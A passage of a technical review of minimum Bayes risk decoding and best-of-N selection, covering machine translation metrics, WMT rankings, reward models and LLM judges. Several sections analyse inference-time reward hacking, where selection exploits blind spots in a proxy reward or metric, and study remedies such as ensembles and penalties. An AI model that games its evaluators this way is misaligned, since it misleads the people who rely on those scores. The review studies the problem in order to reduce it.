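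Under the MQM weights from 2021, a major mistranslation like this would count as much as five minor errors. Selection could therefore remove four awkward phrases, introduce this one error, and make the translation worse overall. A metric that is much more sensitive to awkward phrasing than to a plausible change of meaning would score the result as an improvement.

Each segment had only one annotator, which makes individual ratings less reliable. With 400 segments per language pair, a small benefit could have gone undetected. But random disagreement between annotators would not explain significant harm and is unlikely to hide an improvement as large as the one MetricX predicted.

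### Why the result changed

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the baseline improved. Older translation systems produced clumsy or broken sentences that a learned metric could easily detect, so selection could remove them. Greedy output from a large language model is already fluent. Once the obvious errors are gone, differences between candidates' scores reflect the metric's biases more than translation quality.

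The simple model of selection used earlier shows how large this effect could be. With 128 candidates, and with quality and error varying equally, it gave a real lead of 1.8 standard deviations and a lead in score of 3.7. If a better translation model halves the spread of quality but the metric's errors vary as much as before, the real lead falls to 0.6 of the original standard deviations, and the lead in score falls only to 2.9.

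The real benefit has fallen by two thirds and the apparent benefit by about a fifth. Greedy decoding is usually better than an average sample, so a real lead of 0.6 may not be enough to beat it.

This explains why a benefit would disappear better than it explains why accuracy fell. In the language pairs with plenty of data, greedy output was presumably most fluent already, but selection still improved fluency, so there was room left to improve. Explaining the fall in accuracy also requires assuming that the metrics favor fluency too much over accuracy. The tests with wrong numbers and names found a bias of this kind in COMET.

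Differences in the type of text might also have contributed. Freitag and colleagues tested news, and BLEURT was trained on human ratings that WMT collected mainly on news translations. Metrics may be less reliable for a short exchange with a seller, where the meaning of a phrase depends heavily on context. But in the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, MBR with COMET improved the translations of TED talks but not their large model's German news translations. The type of text therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, while the strength of the baseline is consistent with both results.

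Weak metrics are a less likely explanation. MetricX was one of the best available, and *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) describes a 2023 version as a top performer. A direct test would apply the same metric to weak and strong models on the same texts, with greedy decoding as the baseline for both.

Human ratings of Qwen2.5, a newer family of models, come close to such a test, except for the baseline. Tan and colleagues asked four bilingual annotators to rate English-to-Japanese translations of 50 segments by five sizes of the model. The annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking errors and then giving an overall score from 0 to 100.

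| Model size (parameters) | Single sample | Best of 1,024 by COMETKiwi | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.71 | 62.24 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.66 | 67.42 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.22 | 69.84 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.14 | 73.02 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.42 | 74.58 | 5.2 |

Selection helped at every model size, and the largest model's selected translations scored slightly above the human reference, at 73.49. Metric-based selection is therefore still useful with large language models, but it helped the strongest models much less, as the explanation by Kovacs and colleagues would predict.

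But Tan and colleagues compared selection with a single random sample drawn at a temperature of 1, not with greedy decoding. Part of the improvement, perhaps most of it for the largest model, may therefore come from recovering the quality lost to random sampling. The ratings also cover only fifty segments, and selecting with MBR instead of COMETKiwi might have given different results. The ratings are compatible with the Gemini study, since selection can beat an average sample without beating the greedy translation.

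### Combining metrics

Kovacs and colleagues did beat greedy decoding with an ensemble of many metrics. Each metric ranks all 128 candidates, and the method selects the candidate with the best average rank. Annotators rated these translations significantly better than greedy ones (p < 0.001), meaning that a difference this large would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

Suppose one metric ranks a faulty translation first because of a blind spot, while two others rank it 60th and 70th. Its average rank is about 44, so it loses to a sound translation that the three metrics rank 5th, 8th and 11th, for an average of 8. Averaging ranks also gives metrics with different scales equal weight, and an excessively high score counts only as a first-place rank.

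An ensemble gives no protection if all three metrics rank the faulty translation first. In general, it helps more when the metrics' errors are less correlated. In the simple model with 128 candidates, averaging the scores of eight equally accurate metrics raises the real lead from 1.8 standard deviations to 2.4 if their errors are independent, but only to 2.1 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding more metrics with the same correlation barely increases the lead further, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share.

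The choice of metrics therefore matters more than their number. Retrained copies of one metric are more likely to make the same mistake than metrics that use different information, such as a learned comparison with references, a QE score based on the source and a count of matching characters. But a very inaccurate metric can make the average worse even if the other metrics don't share its errors.

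The 2022 ratings already suggested that combinations work better. For Russian, QE decoding with COMET-QE alone had an MQM score of 76.25 (higher is better), against 79.78 for beam search. Tuned reranking, which combined COMET-QE with three other metrics and the model's probability, reached 85.97. Critical errors fell from 80 to 45. Tuning the weights may also have contributed, so the difference can't be attributed to combining metrics alone.

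Ensembles of reward models face the same limit when they steer language models, since models trained on the same preferences can share errors.

The ensemble improved on greedy decoding, so Gemini's samples must have included translations better than the greedy ones. The single metrics failed because they selected too few of these better translations.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

In the annual WMT competition, human raters judge complete systems' translations of the same texts. The results are weaker evidence about MBR itself, because the systems also differ in their models and training data.

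The preliminary ranking for the 2024 competition averaged scores from MetricX and COMETKiwi. The organisers chose metrics built on different networks to reduce bias. They included COMETKiwi, a QE metric, partly because a poor human reference cannot distort its score, and MetricX partly because a QE metric can overrate text in the wrong language.

This only partly protected against systems that had used COMET, such as Tower-v2, because COMETKiwi is closely related to COMET. Tower-v2 led the automatic ranking for English to Chinese, but human raters ranked GPT-4 first.

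Pombal and colleagues examined this language pair sentence by sentence. They compared both GPT-4 and Tower-v2 with four competitors that had not used COMET, then plotted differences in COMET score against differences in human score. MBR had distorted the relation between COMET and human scores, as it had between COMET and other metrics.

The organisers widened the automatic ranking the next year. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) combined five scores for most language pairs. Three came from the learned metrics MetricX, xCOMET and COMETKiwi, and two came from language models acting as judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A. The judges' instructions included the target language so that fluent text in the wrong language would not get a high score.

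Even so, Kocmi and colleagues warned that the ranking might favour systems that use MBR or QE decoding. They noted that learned metrics often give highly correlated scores, and that some participants had used the same type of language model judge as a reward. The enlarged ranking therefore has the same weakness as any other ensemble whose members share errors.

The results for two systems show how the five scores could disagree. Shy-hunyuan-MT is a translation system with 7 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general-purpose model from Google. Higher is better in every row except the last, where 1 is the best rank. (The organisers reversed the sign of MetricX.)

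| Score | Shy-hunyuan-MT, Arabic | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT, Czech | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Czech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| MetricX | −5.7 | −7.6 | −5.5 | −6.2 |
| xCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.639 | 0.574 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Combined automatic rank | 1.0 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

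For translation from English into both Egyptian Arabic and Czech, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked above Gemini on all three learned metrics but below it with both judges. The five scores had equal weight, so the overall order followed the learned metrics.

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking in all but one language pair but did considerably worse than the top systems in the human evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won in 14 language pairs. Professional annotators used ESA for most pairs and MQM for two.

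Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a strong system. Among systems limited to public data and at most 20 billion parameters, it was in the top group for 10 language pairs, more than any other such system. But the automatic scores overstated its quality. They do not show how much of the overstatement came from selecting among finished translations, because tuning a model on metrics during training can inflate its scores in the same way.

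The exception in the automatic ranking was translation from English into Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal. The organisers did not trust the learned metrics for Bhojpuri, so they used only chrF++. Gemini came first with 40.6 points, while Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 28.8 and ranked in the middle. Its lower rank may be due to the absence of learned metrics, but the system may also be worse at Bhojpuri than at Czech.

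The automatic ranking also affected which systems humans evaluated. With 36 teams taking part, the organisers could not have every system rated. For each language pair, they selected the eight highest-ranked of the smaller, public-data systems, then filled the remaining places, up to about 18 in total, with the highest-ranked of the rest. Systems that were not selected received their automatic rank as the official result. Humans might therefore never rate a system that translated well but had unremarkable metric scores.

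## Experiments with reward models and LLM judges

Reward models and LLM judges score open-ended answers, much as learned metrics score translations. A reward model scores each response by itself, while an LLM judge is a language model that grades responses and can also use a reference answer. Both make errors, and researchers have tested whether MBR selection limits the effect of these errors.

### How best-of-N goes wrong

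In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton reported that optimising against a reward model first raises true quality and then lowers it. The same year, Dubois and colleagues found that with 25 percent noise in the preference labels, about the rate at which human annotators disagree, best-of-N got worse once N passed 16. Jinnai and colleagues later saw a decline beyond 32 samples with reward models trained on little data.

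*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its rank under the reward model, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1 percent of answers are worthless. A random answer has an expected quality of 0.49. The top-ranked of 10 answers has 0.81, but the top-ranked of 128 has only 0.27, because 72 percent of batches that large contain a worthless answer.

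Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, expected true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. This makes the best N easy to find, given true scores for a set of examples. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that properly tuned best-of-N is optimal for win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons a method wins, under minimal conditions on the two models. This method can still lead to reward hacking, so they also propose a variant that provably eliminates it.

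Sampling fewer answers (a smaller N) limits reward hacking but also misses some good answers. Adding the MBR score to the reward is meant to limit hacking while keeping N large.

### Adding the MBR score to the reward

Jinnai and colleagues call their method MBR-BoN. It selects the response y that maximises

R(x, y) + β · (1/N) Σ u(y, y')

where R is the reward, the sum runs over the N sampled responses, and u is the similarity of two responses' embeddings. With β = 0 this is best-of-N. As β grows the reward matters less and less, and in the limit the method is plain MBR selection.

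The experiments used instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for learning from human preferences, and from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. Two language models, Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Dolly (3 billion), generated up to 128 responses per instruction. Three open reward models served as the proxy reward, and a more accurate one, Eurus, served as the gold reward. The proxies ranked responses quite differently from Eurus, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.40 on AlpacaFarm.

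| | SHP-Large | SHP-XL | OASST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with Eurus, AlpacaFarm | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Best β, AlpacaFarm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Best β, helpfulness | 0.05 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Best β, harmlessness | 2 | 2 | 20 |

Reward models use different scales, so β is not comparable across columns. Even within the SHP-Large column, the best β varies by a factor of 40, which means users have to tune it for each task. For OASST, the best value was the largest one tried, so the true optimum may be higher.

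MBR-BoN had a higher gold reward than both best-of-N and plain MBR in most settings. Its proxy reward was lower than that of best-of-N, as expected if it reduces reward hacking. A version that used KL divergence instead of the MBR score barely improved on best-of-N.

On AlpacaFarm, the correlations between the MBR score and distance from the centre of the batch ranged from −0.57 to −0.85, and they were almost the same on hh-rlhf. They were weaker, from −0.39 to −0.67, in a translation test with COMET, which also uses the source text.

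### What a gold reward model can conceal

No human rated these responses. The gold reward comes from Eurus, which is also a reward model and may share errors with the proxies. If Eurus and a proxy overrate the same kind of answer, best-of-N can select such answers without lowering the gold reward.

In one comparison by Jinnai and colleagues, whether the same selections appeared to need correction depended on which reward model was used as the gold reward. SHP-Large and SHP-XL come from the same training procedure and have a correlation of 0.66. With SHP-Large as the proxy and SHP-XL as the gold reward, the best β was close to zero and MBR-BoN had little or no advantage. With the same proxy but OASST or PairRM as the gold reward, the best β was between 0.1 and 1.

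Shared errors of this kind would make best-of-N look better than it is, so the true advantage of MBR-BoN could be larger than the experiments found. But the tuning favored MBR-BoN, because Jinnai and colleagues chose its β using Eurus scores on separate instructions, while best-of-N had no setting tuned to Eurus. If Eurus has a bias, for instance toward longer answers, tuning β can exploit it. They report that ten instructions were enough to find a β that beat best-of-N, so tuning on human ratings would be affordable.

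*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) reports win rates, which show more clearly how often the method helps. Its experiments used the same Mistral model, 128 responses per instruction and Eurus as the gold reward. The table gives each method's percentage win rate against best-of-N, counting ties as half a win, for six of the 15 combinations of dataset and proxy.

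| Dataset and proxy | Correlation with Eurus | Random response | MBR | MBR-BoN | Length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, OASST | 0.39 | 20.5 | 36.0 | 50.6 | 52.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, RM-Mistral | 0.62 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 49.9 | 50.8 |
| Helpfulness, OASST | 0.39 | 23.6 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 52.7 |
| Helpfulness, RM-Mistral | 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.1 | 49.9 | 50.2 |
| Harmlessness, SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3 | 50.7 | 57.1 | 54.2 |
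| Harmlessness, SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 62.2 | 54.8 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations, MBR-BoN won between 49.0 and 52.5 percent of comparisons, so it was roughly level with best-of-N. The two clear gains came on harmlessness, where the SHP models were almost useless as proxies. With SHP-Large, even a random response beat best-of-N more often than not. MBR-BoN therefore helped most where the reward model should not have been in use at all. (An average reward can rise more than a win rate does, if the wins are larger than the losses, which may be why the earlier results look stronger.)

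In the last column, a much simpler rule did at least as well as MBR-BoN in 10 of the 15 combinations, which raises a further doubt. The rule subtracts β/|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response, so the penalty is larger for shorter answers and ignores their content. Either the proxies score longer answers too low or Eurus scores them too high, and only human ratings could settle which.

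Length also explains why the KL version failed. For a single chosen response, the KL penalty favours responses with the highest probability under the language model, which are mostly short. The correlation between length and probability was between −0.85 and −0.92.

### The worst-case argument for a similarity penalty

Ichihara and colleagues also offer a theory of why the penalty should help. They imagine an opponent who changes the rewards after seeing how the method selects, and show that the regularised method maximises reward under the worst change allowed. The changes to any two answers' rewards can differ by at most β times the answers' dissimilarity, so the opponent can't treat similar answers very differently.

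Under this rule, a reward model can overrate an isolated answer much more than the other answers, but it cannot do so for an answer close to most of them, so penalising isolation is a sensible precaution. The rule fits only some errors. A reward model that scores a long answer higher than a short one with the same meaning breaks the rule, because it makes very different errors on two answers that an embedding model would place close together. Ichihara and colleagues did not test whether real reward errors follow the rule.

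The guarantee also covers only a variant that chooses a probability distribution over responses, and this variant was no better than MBR-BoN in practice. The proof has a gap too, because it needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the cosine distance used in the paper does not. For three embeddings at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the distances from the first to the second and from the second to the third add up to 1.0, but the distance from the first to the third is 1.5.

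### An LLM judge as the utility function

Embedding similarity only measures whether two answers resemble each other. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an LLM judge as the utility. The main judge, Prometheus-2-7B, takes the instruction, a grading rubric, a candidate and a reference answer, then generates an explanation and a score from 1 to 5. For MBR, the reference is another sampled answer. The same judge can score answers for best-of-N without a reference.

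They drew 30 answers per instruction from each of five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o then evaluated the selected answers on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an answer beats one written by GPT-4, with a correction for length, and MT-Bench gives a score from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change from greedy decoding.

| Selection rule | AlpacaEval, points | MT-Bench |
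|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with Prometheus | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| MBR with word overlap (ROUGE) | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| MBR with embedding similarity | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.6 | +0.28 |

The small judge improved even the largest models. Llama-3-70B's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 42.7 to 46.0 percent. The gains were larger for writing than for reasoning and levelled off at about 20 candidates.

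Embedding similarity, the utility used in MBR-BoN, did worst. Wu and colleagues suspect that embedding models miss the finer differences between answers with similar meanings. But the result depended on the embedding model. One of the two others they tried improved on greedy decoding by 1.6 points on a pair of Llama models.

MBR also beat best-of-N on MT-Bench with all six judges. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, best-of-N gained 0.06 points over greedy decoding and MBR gained 0.41. Wu and colleagues suggest that judges grade better with a reference and that averaging over 30 references reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Another possible explanation is that MBR uses more judgements. With 30 answers, MBR takes up to 900 judgements while best-of-N takes 30, and on a five-point scale many of those 30 scores will be tied. Scoring every answer 30 times without a reference would show how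 much the reference contributes.

MBR with Prometheus doesn't outperform best-of-N with every reward model. Best-of-N with Starling, a reward model the same size as Prometheus, gained 0.34 points on MT-Bench, compared with 0.28 for MBR with Prometheus, and needed only one score per answer. Starling gives continuous scores, which avoids most ties, and it does much better than Prometheus on a benchmark of chat preferences.

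Another test helps separate consensus from the judge's opinion of quality. Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 models all 30 of their own answers at once and told them to pick the most consistent one and ignore quality. This raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 2.4 points on average, while MBR with Prometheus raised it by 4.9. Agreement alone may account for about half of the gain, although the two methods differ in other ways.

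### Whether related judges selected and evaluated the answers

Using Prometheus to select the answers and GPT-4o to grade them avoids the direct form of metric interference, but the two judges are not fully independent. Prometheus is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. Wu and colleagues place it in a line of work that trains small judges on evaluations written by stronger models, and they note that its scores correlate strongly with GPT-4's. A small judge trained this way could inherit a stronger judge's preferences, including mistaken ones.

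Wu and colleagues checked whether the judges were biased toward GPT-4o by comparing MBR scores with GPT-4o's scores for answers to the same question. The average rank correlations were low, from 0.05 to 0.14 depending on the judge, so they concluded that a strong bias was unlikely. But judges with higher correlations mostly produced larger gains, and a correlation could reflect either agreement about quality or shared taste. The same problem arose with COMET and BLEURT in translation.

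Shared preferences for length or simple features of style do not explain the result. The selected answers were only slightly longer than greedy ones, and always choosing the longest answer lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 3.5 points. Use of lists, variety of vocabulary and reading difficulty hardly changed.

The best independent evidence is a small human study. Four volunteers compared MBR and greedy answers from Llama-2-70B on 60 instructions. They preferred the MBR answer 18 times and the greedy answer 10 times, and called the other 32 pairs equal. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur nearly one time in five. Wu and colleagues say the study rules out reward hacking in their experiments, but it is too small to do so. Its result favors MBR, as GPT-4o's verdict did.

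### Weighting the samples by reward

MBR-BoN adds the reward to a candidate's own score. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues instead use the reward to decide how much each sample counts as a reference. Their method, Optimal Policy MBR, selects the y that maximises

Σ w(y') u(y, y'), where w(y') is proportional to exp(R(x, y')/τ)

and the weights add up to 1. (They write β for τ, but it works differently from the β in MBR-BoN.) The weights come from a standard result in reinforcement learning. If one wants the highest expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the original model, the best distribution is the original one multiplied by exp(R/τ) and rescaled. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, so the method reweights ordinary samples to imitate it.

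A very large τ makes the weights equal, which gives plain MBR. As τ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the sample with the highest reward. That sample is then selected because it is the closest match to itself, so the result is the same as best-of-N.

How well reward-weighted MBR protects against a reward error depends on how much the other samples agree. Suppose 99 of 100 samples have a reward of 0.5 and one bad answer has a mistaken reward of 0.9. Best-of-N selects the bad answer. In MBR with τ = 0.1, that answer has 36 percent of the total weight. If it resembles none of the others, and they have a utility of 0.8 with one another, it scores 0.36 and they score about 0.52, so MBR selects one of them. But if the utility is exact match and no other answer appears more than 30 times, the other answers score at most 0.20 and MBR selects the bad one.

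The method is also sensitive to small differences in reward. In the bridge example, MBR selects the cracked-girder answer over the staffing answer, but at τ = 0.1 a reward just over 0.03 higher for the staffing answer would reverse the choice.

Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues tested Optimal Policy MBR on 500 competition mathematics problems and 164 programming problems, with up to 256 samples each. They checked each solution against the right answer or unit tests, so these results do not depend on a gold reward model. The reward came from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. In mathematics, the two main baselines were best-of-N and a vote weighted by reward. Which of them did better varied, but Optimal Policy MBR usually matched or beat the better one. In programming, it stayed close to best-of-N, the strongest baseline.

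The experiments used τ = 0.1 for most models, tuned on separate problems. For a small Qwen model paired with a much stronger reward model, the best value was 0.001, which is close to best-of-N. The method needs an estimate of how far to trust the reward, which here came from tuning.

The reward can also determine when to stop sampling. One version of the method draws samples until enough of them have high rewards. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a single sample was enough for all but the hardest 15 percent of the mathematics problems. On the programming problems, a reward model trained on mathematics gave low scores throughout, so the method drew far too many samples.

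### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another remedy lowers the reward of answers that the reward model is unlikely to score accurately. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward. This is a form of pessimism, the reinforcement learning principle of assuming the worst about poorly understood options.

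The experiments used OASST as the reward model and drew up to N = 512 answers per question from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). Each table cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
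|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Reward and familiarity | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

Best-of-N lost accuracy on all three benchmarks, and its accuracy collapsed on BIG-Bench Hard. The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K, the only benchmark whose questions Yu and colleagues had used to train the small network. On the other two benchmarks, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward worked best.

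Choosing the most familiar answer is similar to MBR, which chooses the most typical one, but familiarity here depends on earlier training examples, while MBR compares answers to the same question. The main comparison covers three approaches and omits a majority vote over final answers, which would be the obvious alternative.

In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a laundry problem first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That solution also ignored the requested answer format, so part of the method's gain may come from preferring answers in the right format.

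Yu and colleagues criticise regularisers that keep the selected answers close to the model's own distribution, because they can penalise unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They add that the Wasserstein penalty, which is the MBR term in MBR-BoN, is impractical even for moderate N because the computation it requires grows with the square of N. Jinnai and colleagues' timings contradict this for embeddings. Generating 128 responses took 134 seconds, and computing their MBR scores took only another 2, since the embedding model processes each response once and the comparisons are simple arithmetic. The objection applies much more to an LLM judge, which has to read every pair.

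Neither kind of penalty corrects an error on ordinary answers. If a reward model overrates flattery and most of the samples flatter the user, a flattering answer is both typical and familiar, so neither penalty discourages it. An ensemble of reward models, like an ensemble of translation metrics, can correct such an error if some of its members don't share it. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that reward-model ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

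### The model's habits and the judge's tastes

MBR with embedding similarity and MBR with an LLM judge both select the answer with the highest average utility, but they fail in different ways. Embedding similarity does not measure how good an answer is, so it favors answers close to what the language model usually writes. This can be safer than following a bad reward model, as on the harmlessness data, but it works less well than following a good one. Plain MBR won only 6 to 15 percent of comparisons against best-of-N with RM-Mistral, the most accurate proxy.

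A judge can prefer an unusual answer because the answer is better or because the judge is biased. Averaging over references does not remove that bias. In the translation experiments with Prometheus 2, the judge's own score rose while other metrics fell.

The model's habits also affect the judge's scores. When Wu and colleagues used Llama-3 as a judge, they described each reference in the prompt as the "best possible answer provided by a human expert" and told the judge that a good answer should share its content and style. The reference was actually another sample from the model being tested. If most samples contain the same mistake, a judge that follows these instructions will mark down an answer that corrects it.

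Suppose that 90 of 100 answers to a medical question recommend a painkiller, and the other 10 also warn that it is dangerous with blood thinners. With embedding similarity, the selected answer will probably lack the warning, because the 90 are closer on average to the other answers. A judge that scores thorough answers higher might select one with the warning, but it might also select one with an invented warning if any of the samples contained one.

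## Experiments where the samples disagree or share an error

MBR selection favors samples that agree with the others, so its value depends on why the samples agree or disagree. They may disagree because a question has several good answers, or agree because the model makes the same mistake almost every time.

### Three meanings of "conservative"

People who call MBR selection conservative may mean that the output is close to what the model usually produces, that it has low variance (its score changes little from one rater or situation to another), or that it is safe (acting on it is unlikely to cause serious harm).

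MBR is designed to pick the answer closest on average to the model's other samples, as measured by its utility function. This ensures safety only if the model's usual output is safe. In the painkiller example, the most central answer lacks the warning about blood thinners. If raters who don't know of the danger all give it 8 out of 10, its ratings also have low variance, but the answer could still seriously harm a patient.

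### Several good answers

When good answers fall into distinct groups, the most central output may belong to none of them. Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a new job in another city. Of the sampled replies, 45 percent congratulate the user, 45 percent sympathise about leaving friends behind, and 10 percent are bland remarks that do a little of both. Replies in the same group have utility 0.9 with each other. Bland replies have utility 0.6 with replies in either of the other groups, and congratulatory and sympathetic replies have utility 0.1 with each other.

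A bland reply then has an expected utility of 0.63, compared with 0.51 for a congratulation or an expression of sympathy. MBR therefore selects a bland reply, although bland replies are the smallest group. If utilities below 0.7 count as zero, the expected utility of a bland reply drops to 0.09 and that of the others to about 0.41, so MBR selects from one of the large groups.

*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025), by Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, proposes three changes to the utility function that take such groups into account: Clustering, Structure Embeddings and Utility Cutoff. A candidate can belong to a group partly or fully. The paper also introduces a dataset, built from real conversations and instructions, in which the possible responses vary in a controlled way by dialogue act (what a reply does, such as asking or advising), emotion, or format (a sentence,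 a paragraph, a list or a table).

Taking groups into account can prevent a bland compromise, but it doesn't help a small group's replies get selected. If 5 percent of the replies gave a practical warning about moving costs, each of them would have an expected utility of about 0.05 under the cutoff.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, combine the samples instead of choosing one. They convert each response into a simpler structure, such as a set of answers, and compute the structure with the lowest expected loss, even if no sample matches it. For sets, their main loss is the Hamming distance, the number of answers found in only one of the two sets. The best set then contains every answer that appears in at least half of the samples.

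They tested this with 20 samples per question on MAQA, a dataset of questions with several correct answers. The table gives the average Hamming distance from the reference answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Beam search | MBR choice among samples | Combined set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.892 | 0.838 | 0.729 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.953 | 0.917 | 0.858 |
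| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.525 |

Combining samples helped most when they varied most. It beat the MBR choice by at most 0.006 on F1, which penalizes both missing and wrong answers.

The rule discards minority answers by design. In one example, three samples answer the question of which oceans border the USA, and each names a different one, the Pacific, the Atlantic or the Indian Ocean. None of these appears in half the samples, so the rule returns an empty set. Tomov and colleagues regard this as a useful way to abstain, but it removes two correct answers along with the wrong one. Their reference answer for a similar question lists only the Pacific and the Atlantic, although the Arctic Ocean borders Alaska. A sample that named the Arctic would probably be rare, and it would be marked wrong despite being correct.

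The threshold of one half comes from the loss, which counts a missing answer and a false one as equally bad. In general, an item that appears in a share p of the samples belongs in the set if

p ≥ cost of a false item / (cost of a false item + cost of a missing item)

If omitting a medical warning were 19 times as harmful as including a false one, the threshold for including a warning would be 5 percent. A warning found in one sample in ten would be kept, but so would an equally common invented one. A utility function that reflects the consequences of errors can therefore make the result safer, even when that makes it differ from the model's usual output.

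### Averaging or preparing for the worst

Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, studied tasks on which experts disagree, including how to tutor a pupil who has made a mistake in mathematics. Their main rule is related to MBR but compares each reply with possible teaching strategies instead of with other replies. It selects the reply y that maximises

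Σ p(ω | x) u(y, ω)

where ω is a strategy, such as asking a guiding question, and p(ω | x) is the estimated probability that a teacher would use it. The alternative, called minmax, selects the reply with the highest utility under the worst strategy in a set of plausible ones. A method called conformal prediction builds the set, with the aim of including the teacher's strategy 95 percent of the time.

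A tutoring model with 7 billion parameters wrote 32 replies for each pupil. An LLM judge supplied the utilities, and a different reward model evaluated the selected replies.

| Selection | Reward | Win rate against a random sample | Win rate against the human reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.858 | | 71.6% |
| Average over strategies | 0.892 | 54.3% | 75.4% |
| Minmax | 0.809 | 39.3% | 62.2% |

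Minmax did worse than picking a reply at random. Daheim and Gurevych found that more than half of the plausible sets included giving a generic reply and telling the pupil the solution. These strategies had the lowest utility, so minmax chose replies that suited them. Telling pupils the solution too early can slow their learning, so optimizing for the worst case made the replies less safe for the pupil.

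The plausible sets were very wide too, containing 77 percent of all strategies on average, because the model that predicted the teacher's strategy was right only 47 percent of the time. Minmax did better at writing reviews of research papers. With Qwen3, it scored highest on three of four criteria for one set of papers. With a Mistral model, however, increasing the number of candidate reviews from 16 to 192 improved the results of averaging but worsened those of minmax.

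### When people disagree about an answer

People can also disagree about how good a single answer is. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, select answers that have high ratings and little disagreement between raters. Their method does not compare answers with one another, so it is not MBR, but it aims directly at low variance. Given ratings r₁ to rₙ, the value of an answer is

V = −(1/β) log[(1/n) Σ exp(−β rᵢ)]

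where β sets how strongly low ratings count. Suppose four people rate answer A 9, 9, 9 and 3, and all rate answer B 7. A has the higher average, 7.5. With β = 0.1, A's value is 7.1 and it still wins. With β = 1, its value falls to 4.4, so B wins.

One version of the method, DARC-τ, excludes answers whose average exceeds V by more than a limit τ. Another, DARC-ε, takes the answers whose V is within ε of the best and picks the one raters disagree on least.

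Zou and colleagues tested the methods on MT-Bench, using some raters to select answers and others to evaluate them. The table covers the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement. Regularised best-of-N comes from Jinnai and colleagues.

| Method | Average human rating | Spread between raters | Average for the worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| Regularised best-of-N | 7.95 | 0.81 | 7.29 |
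| DARC | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
| DARC-ε | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

The average rating also rose, which is surprising because the method gives up some average quality to reduce risk. One likely reason is the winner's curse, which affects best-of-N most when it relies on a few widely varying ratings. The benefit was concentrated on prompts where people disagreed. Against best-of-N, DARC-ε tied on 80 of the 100 prompts with the least disagreement. On the 100 with the most, it won 51 and lost 4.

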